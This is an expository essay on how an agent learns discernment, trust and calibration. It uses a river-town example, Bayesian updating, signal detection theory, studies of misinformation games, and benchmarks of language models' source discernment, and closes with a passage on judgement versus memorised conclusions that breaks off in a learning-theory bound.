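# How an Agent Can Learn What to Believe: Discernment, Trust and Calibration Acquired Through Experience

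## The problem and the basic terms

Most of what a person believes comes from other people, documents and instruments, and a fairly small part comes from what they have seen first-hand. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, ask when beliefs acquired this way are good ones. Psychologists, statisticians and builders of artificial agents study the related question of how an agent that starts with few settled opinions could become good at telling what to believe. The agent has to learn which claims to accept, which sources to trust and how confident to be. An agent that can act in the world has an advantage over one that only listens, because it can check claims for itself.

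Suppose a woman has just moved to a river town where she knows nobody. Every morning she has to cross the river to get to work, by ferry or by a footbridge that the town shuts when the water is high. Her landlord talks confidently about both. The woman at the bakery gives shorter answers. A painted sign at the end of the street points to the ferry landing, a gauge on the quay shows the height of the river, and an app on her phone marks the bridge as open or shut. All of these are sources, meaning anything that reports on the world. Their reports sometimes conflict, and she cannot tell by looking at them which ones are out of date. But the bridge is ten minutes away, and on most days she can walk there and see whether it is open.

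Philosophers who write about testimony (claims that someone accepts or considers because another person asserts them) have long used a less detailed version of this story. In a case that the philosopher Lackey calls CHICAGO VISITOR, Morris gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower. Lackey uses the case against the view that knowledge is always a credit to the knower's own ability. Wayne Riggs, whose reply Lackey quotes, thinks that accepting whatever a random stranger says is "terrible epistemic practice". Gelfert, in *Beyond the ‘null setting’*, describes the request for directions as the paradigm of a highly stylised example. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* remarks that even in this example the hearer will probably soon notice whether the speaker is a local. For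 a theory of learning, the main thing missing is what happens after the hearer gets an answer. The case ends once Morris has asked, whereas the newcomer will meet the same landlord at breakfast, after she has seen the bridge.

### The agent's loop

She wakes up with opinions, some stronger than others. It has rained all week, so she thinks the bridge is probably shut. Then reports and observations come in. The landlord says the bridge is open, and she sees that the rain has stopped. She acts on what she now believes, which may mean heading for the bridge or the ferry, or stopping at the bakery for five minutes to ask someone else. After that she sees some of the outcomes. If she walks to the bridge, she learns whether it was open, but if she takes the ferry, she may never find out. Finally, she revises her opinions about both the river and the landlord, and she starts the next day with those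 revised opinions.

In Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent of this sort is reduced to three features: it can sense the state of its environment to some extent, its actions affect that state, and it has a goal. The goal matters for belief too, because it determines which questions are worth the effort of answering. *Knowledge and Acting*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes two stores that the loop draws on. A "knowledge base" is the agent's long-term memory, and a "belief state" is a short-term model of its current surroundings. The newcomer would store in her knowledge base that the landlord is usually right about ferries, and in her belief state that the bridge is shut this morning. The same textbook cautions that what AI researchers call an agent's knowledge need not be true and is justified by its usefulness.

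### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The newcomer's credence that the bridge is open might be 0.2. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum counts belief and certainty among the purely representational attitudes, and credence belongs with them. The newcomer's 0.2 doesn't measure how she feels about the claim or how well she could defend it.

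The traditional argument that credences should behave like probabilities is based on betting. Suppose that someone with a credence of 0.2 in a claim will pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She pays $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other, and because exactly one of them pays out, she loses $5 whatever happens. One objection is that some people hate gambling and would refuse a bet even on something they are sure of, so betting is at best a rough guide to credence. A second argument is based on accuracy instead. If the newcomer puts 0.75 on "open" and 0.30 on "shut", she could move to 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1. Measured by squared distance from the truth, the new pair is slightly more accurate whether the bridge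 is open or shut, and she can know this without knowing anything about the river.

### Evidence and conditionalisation

Conditionalisation is the standard rule for revising a credence in response to new evidence. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* gives it as q(A) = p(A|E), where p is the agent's old credences, q is the new ones, A is any claim, and E is everything the agent has just learned. The term p(A|E) is the old credence in A on the supposition that E is true.

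The word "everything" needs care, because when the landlord says that the bridge is open, the newcomer learns that he said so, not that it is open. If she treated the content of his remark as her evidence, the rule would set her credence that the bridge is open to 1, and conditionalisation could never lower it again, whatever she heard later.

Suppose her credence in "open" is 0.2 before breakfast, and the landlord says "open" on 80% of the days when the bridge is open and 20% of the days when it is shut. The bridge's state and the landlord's report together give four possibilities. She assigns zero credence to those the evidence rules out, then scales up her credences in the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

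| Possibility | Before | Zeroed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, landlord says "open" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bridge open, landlord says "shut" | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge shut, landlord says "open" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bridge shut, landlord says "shut" | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence that the bridge is open has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why her credences in the two surviving possibilities are multiplied by the same factor. The landlord's remark is equally compatible with both, so it gives her no reason to change the ratio between them.

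Sometimes the evidence is doubtful. Suppose she sees the notice on the bridge from a distance, at dusk, and is 70% sure that it reads "open". If her credence that the bridge is open would be 0.9 given that notice and 0.1 given a notice reading "shut", she can take the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, as her new credence. This is Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of the rule. It has two drawbacks, as *Conditionalization* explains. It doesn't determine how sure the glimpse should have made her, and her final credence can depend on the order in which she takes in several such glimpses.

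### The same update in odds

The arithmetic gets easier in odds. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4: one part for, four parts against. University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* puts the rule in this form: the posterior odds (those after the evidence) equal the prior odds (those before it) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The landlord's remark is four times likelier if the bridge is open, 80% against 20%. So

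1 : 4 prior odds, times 4 : 1, gives 4 : 4, which is 1 : 1.

Even odds are a credence of 0.5, as in the table.

The prior odds represent what she thought beforehand, and the ratio measures how strong the remark is as evidence. If the woman at the bakery also says "open", and her word is independent of the landlord's and just as reliable, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the credence to 0.8. If the woman at the bakery is only repeating what the landlord told her, she was equally likely to say "open" whether or not that was true, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

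A source can catch more of the true cases than the landlord does and still provide weaker evidence, because it gives more false alarms. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a patient whose odds of being sick are also 1 to 4, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. The test's likelihood ratio is only 3, so a positive result raises the odds to 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43, and the patient is still more likely healthy than sick.

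### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a source's report is true, within a stated range of questions, and it can change with the range. Out of 100 mornings like this one, the bridge is open on 20 and the landlord gets 16 of them right; it is shut on 80 and he gets 64 right. His reports about the bridge are therefore 80% reliable overall. Yet he says "open" on 32 mornings and is right on only 16, or half, while he says "shut" on 68 and is right on 64, or 94%. The newcomer would therefore be wrong to set her credence at 0.8 when he says "open". These figures also don't measure his reliability about ferries.

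A source can also be reliable without anyone knowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses whether a hearer needs beliefs about the speaker's reliability or whether it is enough that the speaker is reliable, a question on which philosophers disagree. But an agent who has to choose between two sources that contradict each other can't make much use of reliability she doesn't know about.

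### Three things to learn

In the worked update, the newcomer already knew the rule and how often the landlord says "open" on each kind of day. A real newcomer knows neither and has three things to learn.

The most visible is which claims are true: whether the bridge is open, when the last ferry leaves.

She also learns how good each source is, and the 80% and the 20% would have to come from this. She learns it partly by comparing reports with what she finds at the bridge, though a surprising report may reasonably change her view of the river and the landlord at the same time.

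The remaining one is how to weigh evidence at all. Conditionalisation does not settle this, because the effect of evidence depends on the agent's prior credences. Suppose the ferry has left on time for a hundred mornings. If the newcomer began by thinking that ferries differ in punctuality and that this one might be punctual, she should now be more confident that it will leave on time tomorrow. If she began by treating each morning as a separate toss of a coin whose bias she already knew, her confidence should not change. If she began by thinking that every engine has a limited number of good starts, she should now be less confident. All three sets of prior credences are coherent, and she conditionalises correctly in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a hundred black ravens and calls the general difficulty the problem of the priors.

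Subjective Bayesians accept the result and allow any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, usually some version of the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal credence when no evidence favours one over another. The credences it gives depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the newcomer considers only "open" and "shut", her credence that the bridge is open starts at 1/2, but if she divides "shut" into "shut for high water" and "shut for repairs", it starts at 1/3. So she needs something more than the formula, whether she brings it with her or learns it in the town.

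Now suppose that the previous tenant has left her a notebook with two hundred correct answers about the town. It looks like a shortcut, and for those two hundred questions it is one. The trouble starts with the first question that the tenant didn't think of, because then she has to ask somebody, and a list of answers does not include a ranking of people. Trouble also starts when the town changes. An entry reading "the bridge is open" looks the same on the page after the flood as before it. (Strict conditionalisation has a related fault of its own: as *Conditionalization* points out, someone who is certain on Thursday that "today is Thursday" would have to stay certain of it on Friday.)

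She could learn something about the landlord and the baker by asking them some of the questions in the notebook and checking who does better. This takes more than storing the answers, because she has to compare the two sources and decide what the comparison is worth. She still has to work out whether getting nine out of ten questions right about shop hours is a reason to trust someone about the river, and how many wrong answers should make her stop asking him. Memorizing all two hundred answers wouldn't settle either question.

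### Language models and reinforcement learning

Some of the learners in this subject are language models, which are AI systems that developers train to continue text. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

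Training on text in this way is a kind of imitation. The system gets an example of what to produce, and training adjusts it towards that example. Sutton and Barto call such feedback instructive because it indicates the correct action regardless of what the learner did.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. The learner tries an action and gets a number that shows how good that action was. The number doesn't show whether another action would have been better, so the learner has to try alternatives to find out. In the town example, the learner is like the newcomer on her own with a watch, who knows how long today's route took but nothing about the routes she didn't take.

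Neither kind of training directly optimizes for truth. A model that learns to continue the landlord's sentences scores better if it also predicts his mistakes, and a model that learns from reward becomes more truthful only to the extent that true answers get more reward.

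## What discernment is, and how it differs from scepticism

Anyone training an agent towards the truth needs a way to tell whether it is getting better at sorting true claims from false ones. That measure has to count the true claims the agent accepts as well as the false ones it rejects. If the newcomer in the river town stopped believing anybody, her landlord could never mislead her again, but she would also ignore him on the mornings when he was right.

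Discernment is the ability to respond differently to true and false claims, or to reliable and unreliable sources. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject claims, whether they are true or false. Misinformation researchers use "scepticism" to mean a response bias towards rejecting claims. A person can be very sceptical and have very little discernment, or the reverse.

### Signal detection

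Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure discernment and scepticism separately. It applies whenever someone has to sort cases into two kinds on uncertain evidence. Stafford's example, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, is deciding whether a radar blip is a plane or static.

Take a reader who looks at headlines and accepts or rejects each one. Her hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that she accepts. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false headlines that she accepts. The theory assumes that every headline strikes her as more or less plausible, that true headlines strike her as more plausible on average, and that the two groups overlap. She accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

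d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves and measures discernment. The second, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. She leans towards rejecting if c is positive and towards accepting if it is negative.

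Suppose she accepts 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. Then z(H) is 0.842 and z(F) is −0.253, so d′ is about 1.10 and c is about −0.29. After a course on fake news, she accepts 65% of true headlines and 25% of false ones.

| Reader | Accepts true | Accepts false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After the course | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 |
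| What a better course might do | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |

She has become more sceptical, since c has gone from negative to positive, but d′ has barely moved, so she is about as discerning as before. The people who run the course could still truthfully announce that her belief in false headlines fell from 40% to 25%.

Whether the change helps her depends on what she reads. If half the headlines she reads are true, she judges 70% of them correctly both before and after. If 90% are true, her accuracy falls from 78% to 66%, and if only 10% are true, it rises from 62% to 74%. So scepticism can be a sensible policy when most headlines are false, even though it doesn't make her better at telling true ones from false ones.

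### How people judge the news

The largest body of evidence on human discernment comes from experiments in which people rate the accuracy of real headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles, with 303 estimates and 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In nearly all the experiments, each participant rated both true headlines and false ones that fact-checkers had debunked.

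The meta-analysis measured discernment as the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. The pooled difference was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large, and 298 of the 303 estimates were positive. It measured scepticism by comparing how far true headlines were rated below the top of the scale with how far false ones were rated above the bottom. If true headlines average 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 and false ones average 0.36, the errors are 0.40 and 0.36, so the raters are slightly biased towards disbelief. Across all the studies, this bias was 0.32 standard deviations. Among the 42,074 participants with individual ratings, about 80% rated true news above false news on average, and 59% were biased towards scepticism.

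Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other political side (by 0.78 standard deviations), but found no significant difference in how well they told true from false. Partisan readers seem to require more convincing before they believe unwelcome news, while keeping roughly the same ability to sort true from false. Discernment was also not significantly better in studies that displayed a headline's source than in studies that left it out, though this compares different experiments and doesn't show how seeing the source would affect any one reader.

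These results may not fully carry over to ordinary reading, because asking people to rate accuracy probably makes them attend to it more than they do while scrolling. The results also depend on how the headlines are chosen. Three papers in the collection used headlines gathered automatically from news outlets as they appeared, without waiting for fact-checkers to pick out the false ones. They found lower discernment, and their participants leaned towards credulity. So a discernment score, like a source's reliability, applies only to a stated range of questions. The finding that people are too sceptical is less certain than the finding that they can tell true news from false, because the direction of the bias changed with the sample of news.

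Some people are also more discerning than others. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 choices by 11,561 Americans, separates discernment, which it calls discrimination, from response bias in the same way. According to the summary in the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, older adults, Democrats and people who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false.

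### The dispute over inoculation games

If discernment varies, a short course might be able to teach it. The best-known attempts are games based on "inoculation", the idea that exposure to a weakened dose of misinformation builds resistance to the real thing. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake-news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, practising six techniques such as impersonating people and inventing conspiracies. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Researchers usually ask players to rate true and false headlines before and after playing. In the first evaluation, in 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, while their ratings of true headlines barely changed. Some later papers left the true headlines out of the main analysis or didn't report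 them at all, which makes it impossible to tell whether players became better at judging headlines or just more suspicious.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data from five such papers. Players had rated headlines from 1 to 7, so the researchers could set the cut-off at each point on the scale in turn, calculate H and F each time, and plot the results as a curve. The area under that curve is the chance that a player rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This measure doesn't assume two equal bell curves. The researchers measured response bias with an index from −1 (accepts everything) to +1 (rejects everything).

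In one experiment, the area for 96 *Bad News* players went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their bias index went from 0.07 to 0.24. The control group changed little on either measure. Most of the other comparisons looked similar. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its researchers had invented the false headlines, and the true ones were major news stories that many players would already have known. In an experiment on *Go Viral!*, the area rose from 0.86 to 0.89 for people who played the game and from 0.84 to 0.86 for people who played Tetris.

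Iyengar and colleagues found an exception to this pattern. They tested 1,002 people in India, and discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the later set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and response bias didn't change significantly either. They acknowledge weaknesses in their study, including that each test had only eight headlines and that there was no control group.

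Defenders of inoculation have replied with their own signal detection analyses. They pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants, covering videos as well as games, and concluded that inoculation improves discrimination without making people more suspicious of everything.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Seabrooke and colleagues list earlier experiments in which nearly every estimate for people who played *Bad News* shows a gain in discrimination, but most of the gains are below 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment with a hundred players would usually fail to detect an effect that small, while a pooled analysis could detect it. Many of the experiments also lack a control group, so some of the gain could come from practice. Most of the data seem compatible with a small real benefit but not a large one, at least from the game on its own.

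Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might not teach much discernment. It trains people to spot false news but gives little practice in recognising true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable papers. And people often judge headlines by a sense they can't put into rules, so examples with feedback might teach them better. Leder and colleagues added feedback exercises after the game and reported better discrimination, though Seabrooke and colleagues consider the improvement negligible.

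### Learn2Discern

In a headline experiment, participants judge only whether a claim is true. An agent that reads the web also has to decide how much to change its beliefs, given who is making the claim. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for this ability.

Ashkinaze and colleagues first ask a language model a question with a numerical answer, such as what Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers was in 1984, and record its answer as the prior. Then they multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, tell the model that a named news site gave the resulting figure, and ask for its answer again, which is the posterior. The 4,248 test questions come from trivia collections, web searches, a long-running survey of American opinion and World Bank statistics. The 132 news sites vary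 in popularity and in reliability, which they take from a score that combines several sets of expert ratings. Reliable sites are no more likely than unreliable ones to be paired with the true figure, so the effects of the source and the claim can be measured separately.

They propose three axioms for how a model should behave.

Source discernment requires a model to change its answer more when the source is more reliable. The measure is the rank correlation (ρ) between the size of the change, |posterior − prior|, and the site's reliability. A value of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 would mean no relation.

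Truth discernment requires a model to change its answer more when a source's claim would bring it closer to the truth. The measure here is the rank correlation between the size of the change and the improvement the claim would bring, |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|. Suppose a model answers that Africa has 50 countries, when the answer is 54. The improvement is 4 − 1 = 3 for a claim of 53, and 4 − 14 = −10 for a claim of 40.

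Correct defence measures how often a model with a correct prior keeps its answer when a source contradicts it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American chatbot users to check whether these axioms matter to other people. About 96% agreed with the axiom on sources, 93% with the one on truth and 84% with the one on defending a correct answer. Most said they would trust a model less if it broke these axioms.

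The team ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. These are the scores for some of them:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | −0.007 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Source discernment was close to zero everywhere. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared trials with the same question and the same distortion, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability (ρ of 0.07 against 0.03), though neither had much. Newer and larger models mostly did better on truth discernment and correct defence, but they didn't show the same progress on source discernment, where GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o.

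The models may be unable to tell which sites are reliable, or they may be able to tell but not use that information. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a different prompt, which told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then to update more for reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert ratings, so they could partly tell which sites were reliable. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the experts'. The researchers conclude that the models both misjudge sources and fail to apply their own judgements fully.

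The 0.46 comes from models that had just been told to act on their ratings, so it doesn't show how much they would use them unprompted. A perfect score of 1 is also probably unattainable, because moving halfway towards a claim is a huge step on a question about a country's population and a small one on a question about percentages.

A critic could also object that a user's remark about what a website said is hearsay, which a careful model might reasonably discount. The team tested this by telling GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that each had found the claim itself in a web search, but source discernment stayed near zero.

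The newest models in the set are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the only one from Anthropic is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark results don't cover any model released in 2026, or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Truth discernment rose so much from GPT-4o to GPT-5 that the scores on that axiom could well be out of date. There is less reason to expect a change in the near-zero scores on sources, but one is possible.

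### The SMeL Test

In Learn2Discern, a model often already knows something about the answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, removed that help by generating documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants, and the models were told to disregard untrustworthy documents. When the only relevant document was dubious, every model tested repeated its contents more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did much better when a good source and a bad one contradicted each other, especially those that reason at length before answering. All could identify the better sources when asked.

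A model that always answered "I don't know" would get full marks on the task with a single dubious document, as it would on a count of rejected falsehoods, but not on the task with contradictory sources. The models did better with contradictory sources, so they seem to register quality to some degree, but to copy whatever they are given when they have nothing to compare it with. Neither benchmark tests the separate skill of learning from a source's past record, because neither provides one.

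### Can an agent follow the axioms?

An agent can use "Keep a correct prior" as a rule only if it knows that its prior is correct. Suppose the newcomer's credence that the bridge is open is 0.6, and the landlord, who is right 80% of the time whether the bridge is open or shut, says that it is shut. Her odds that it is open fall from 3:2 to 3:8, a credence of about 0.27, and she changes her mind. If the bridge is in fact open, she has given up a correct answer and broken the axiom, even though she reasoned correctly. The same reasoning would have corrected a mistake if the bridge had been shut, and she couldn't have known beforehand which was the case.

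The score for correct defence also rewards a fixed habit, since a model that never changed its answer would get 100%. The score is informative only alongside the rate at which the model keeps wrong answers, just as a hit rate needs a false-alarm rate. In Learn2Discern, the models kept a correct answer about 72% of the time when a source contradicted it, and the published breakdown of outcomes implies that they kept a wrong answer about 32% of the time. This gap means they weren't simply refusing to change their answers, and they probably held on more firmly where they had better grounds. An agent can follow the axiom only to the extent that its confidence is a guide to its accuracy, which is the question of calibration.

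Truth discernment has a similar problem, because the model isn't given the truth. If two equally good sources disagree about how many countries Africa has, the model needs some independent knowledge of what is plausible, perhaps a partial list of countries, to move further towards 53 than towards 40. An agent without such knowledge can do better than chance only by judging the sources. Consistent with this, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made a higher ratio of good updates to bad ones on the sets of questions where their priors were already more accurate (ρ = 0.58).

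Another difficulty is that the benchmark measures truth discernment by how far a model's answer moves, rather than by what fraction of the distance to the claim it moves. Suppose a model that answered 50 hears the correct figure, 54, and adopts it, a change of 4. When it hears 162, it moves only 5% of the way, a change of 5.6. By this measure it responded more to the worse claim, although it was twenty times as responsive to the good one. A model that moved the same fraction of the way towards every claim would tend to score below zero whenever its priors were roughly right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of −0.25 therefore doesn't show that it preferred falsehoods, and models that scored around zero may have some discernment. Measuring the fraction would avoid this problem, and Ashkinaze and colleagues use it when they simulate the benefit of better truth discernment. Their result on sources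 is more reliable, because they checked it with the question and the distortion held fixed.

An agent could follow the axiom on sources more directly, since it can have an opinion about a source without knowing the answer. The axiom still needs an exception for an agent that is nearly certain of an answer, which should barely change its mind for any source, reliable or not. The benchmark records only the model's answer, not its confidence, so some of the low source discernment in a model like GPT-5 could come from questions on which it was rightly confident.

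The best argument for the axioms is that they describe results for an outsider to measure. An examiner who knows the answers can fairly mark a student on whether she got them right, even though "give the right answer" would be useless advice during the exam. Similarly, in signal detection, the experimenter knows which headlines are true and the reader doesn't. A developer could also reward a model for good outcomes on questions with known answers, and let it discover which cues predict those outcomes, such as how familiar a topic is or who is speaking. But if the developer rewarded the model only for defending correct answers, the easiest thing for it to learn would be never to change its mind.

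## Judgement and memorised conclusions

The notebook the previous tenant left the newcomer is full of memorised conclusions, which are answers someone has stored but can't rederive, test or revise when conditions change. They may well be true, and while conditions stay the same they can be as useful as real understanding.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares two men who lead travellers to the town of Larissa. One knows the way, and the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. The second man is just as good a guide as long as he keeps that opinion. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more. Socrates answers that correct opinions are like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down. An untied statue isn't worth much because it won't stay, and correct opinions also leave people's heads unless something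 holds them there. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation, available on Perseus, that something is "causal reasoning". In the version Haslanger uses in *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for philosophy students, it is "an account of the reason why".

The road to Larissa is a slightly odd example, because walking it doesn't teach anyone why Larissa is where it is. But the walk does give a guide other beliefs to check the route against. If a stranger at a fork insists that Larissa is to the left, a guide who has been there remembers a mill on the right-hand road and can look for it. A guide who has only memorised the route can only set his opinion against the stranger's, and he might reasonably give it up. If a landslide has blocked the road, the guide with the memorised opinion will lead everyone up to the rocks, while the one who knows the country may find a way round. So someone can abandon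 a memorised conclusion when it is true, or keep it after it has become false. Plato worries mainly about the first failure, but a learner has to worry about both.

### Rules and the ability to apply them

Suppose the newcomer in the river town tries to tie her opinions down with rules. She writes, "If the river is high, take the ferry." The next morning the gauge stands just below the red mark and the water is rising, and she has to decide whether that counts as high. She could add a rule that the river is high whenever it is within ten centimetres of the mark and rising. But when a passing barge makes the water slop up and down, she has to decide whether that counts as rising.

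Kant turned this difficulty into an argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A133/B172 in the standard numbering). Judgement, in his sense, is the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. The argument goes like this:

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person has to judge that the case falls under it.
2. Suppose that judging always consists of applying another rule.
3. Then she also has to judge that the case falls under that other rule, which takes a further rule, and so on without end.
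4. Nobody can get through an endless series, but people do manage to apply rules.
5. So judging doesn't always consist of applying another rule.

Kant concluded that teachers can give a student rules, but that judgement is a talent the student can only practise. A doctor may know many excellent rules and still go wrong with a particular patient, either because he lacks the talent or because he hasn't had enough practice on real cases.

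Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a truth about how to act and then following it. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required them to consider another truth first, nobody could start. Ryle took this to show that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. Many people can argue well or tell a good joke without being able to state the principles they follow.

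The best-known reply is Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001), which defends intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They point out that Ryle's regress depends on the assumption that using a piece of knowledge takes a separate act of considering it, and they reject that assumption. In an example they borrow from Carl Ginet, a man leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using his knowledge that the door opens that way without needing to think about it. Applied to the argument above, their view contradicts premise 1, because it allows a person to act on a rule she knows without separately judging that the rule fits.

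If the reply works, it defeats Ryle's conclusion that knowing how can't be knowledge of truths. It is less of a problem for Kant, who could say that acting on a rule without consulting a further one is what he meant by judgement. Intellectualists also have to explain how a person can watch a cyclist, know that *that* is a way to ride, and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answer that she has to know this truth under a "practical mode of presentation", but critics suspect that the phrase brings back the ability they were trying to explain. Both sides can agree that someone who has only read a true sentence about how to ride doesn't yet know how to ride.

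The regress also leaves room for mechanical judgement. A pocket calculator adds two numbers without looking up a rule for addition, because its circuits produce the sum directly from the input. Similarly, practice could change a person so that she responds correctly to a rising river. The argument rules out getting all of one's judgement by adding sentences to a list.

### Would the belief grow back?

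A memorised conclusion can feel like understanding. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggests testing for this by asking, "How would I regenerate the thought if it were deleted?" Anyone who finds an answer should then imagine losing the knowledge that answer relies on as well. Suppose the newcomer forgot that the bridge shuts when the gauge passes three metres. She could recover the figure by noting the gauge and the bridge every morning for a few weeks. If she also forgot that the height of the river matters, she would have to notice that the bridge tends to shut after rain and ask what rain does. The more she could forget and still work out again, the better she understands why the bridge shuts.

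The test also shows who could improve on an idea. Yudkowsky imagines someone who owns a device for counting sheep but couldn't have invented it. The owner sees a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes, but doesn't realise, as the inventor would, that a plant like that could partly automate the counting.

In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky describes an earlier way of failing. A teacher shows her class a metal plate beside a hot radiator and asks why the side further from the radiator is warmer. A student who remembers some phrases from the course says, "Maybe because of heat conduction?" Conduction would normally make the nearer side warmer, so the answer explains nothing. The student would have given it whichever side was warmer, because it is a password, said in the hope of getting a mark.

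The two essays describe different tests. A password doesn't lead its owner to expect anything in particular, so the untravelled guide's opinion about Larissa isn't one. He expects to see the town at the end of this road and would be surprised by the sea. But if he forgot his opinion, he couldn't work it out again.

Taken literally, the regrowth test is too strict. Almost nobody could rederive the date of a battle or the boiling point of mercury. But most people could look these up again and would have some idea which books to trust, so it seems fair to count relearning a fact from good sources as regrowth. The test is also too lenient, because false beliefs can grow back. If a man's prejudice comes from his habit of noticing only the cases that fit it, he would probably soon form it again if he lost it. Regrowth shows that something in the learner produces the belief, but not whether the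 same process tends to produce true beliefs.

### How many examples a rule needs

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can do from a limited number of examples, gives a precise way to distinguish a rule from a list of answers. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no signs might bear on whether the bridge is open, such as whether it rained overnight, whether it is Sunday, or whether there is a red flag on the quay. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of morning. Suppose the newcomer also assumes that the town shuts the bridge whenever any of certain signs is present, but she doesn't know which signs those are. Each sign either counts or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰ possible rules.

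She can start with all 20 signs on her own copy of the list. Each time she finds the bridge open, she crosses off every sign that was present that morning. This always leaves her with a rule that fits everything she has seen, so learning theorists would call her a consistent learner. But a wrong rule could also fit everything so far by luck, so she needs to know how many mornings are enough.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of mornings. The chance that one bad rule fits a randomly chosen morning is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it fits m independent mornings is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If H is the class of rules and |H| is the number of rules in it, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). For this to be no more than δ, it is enough that

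m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

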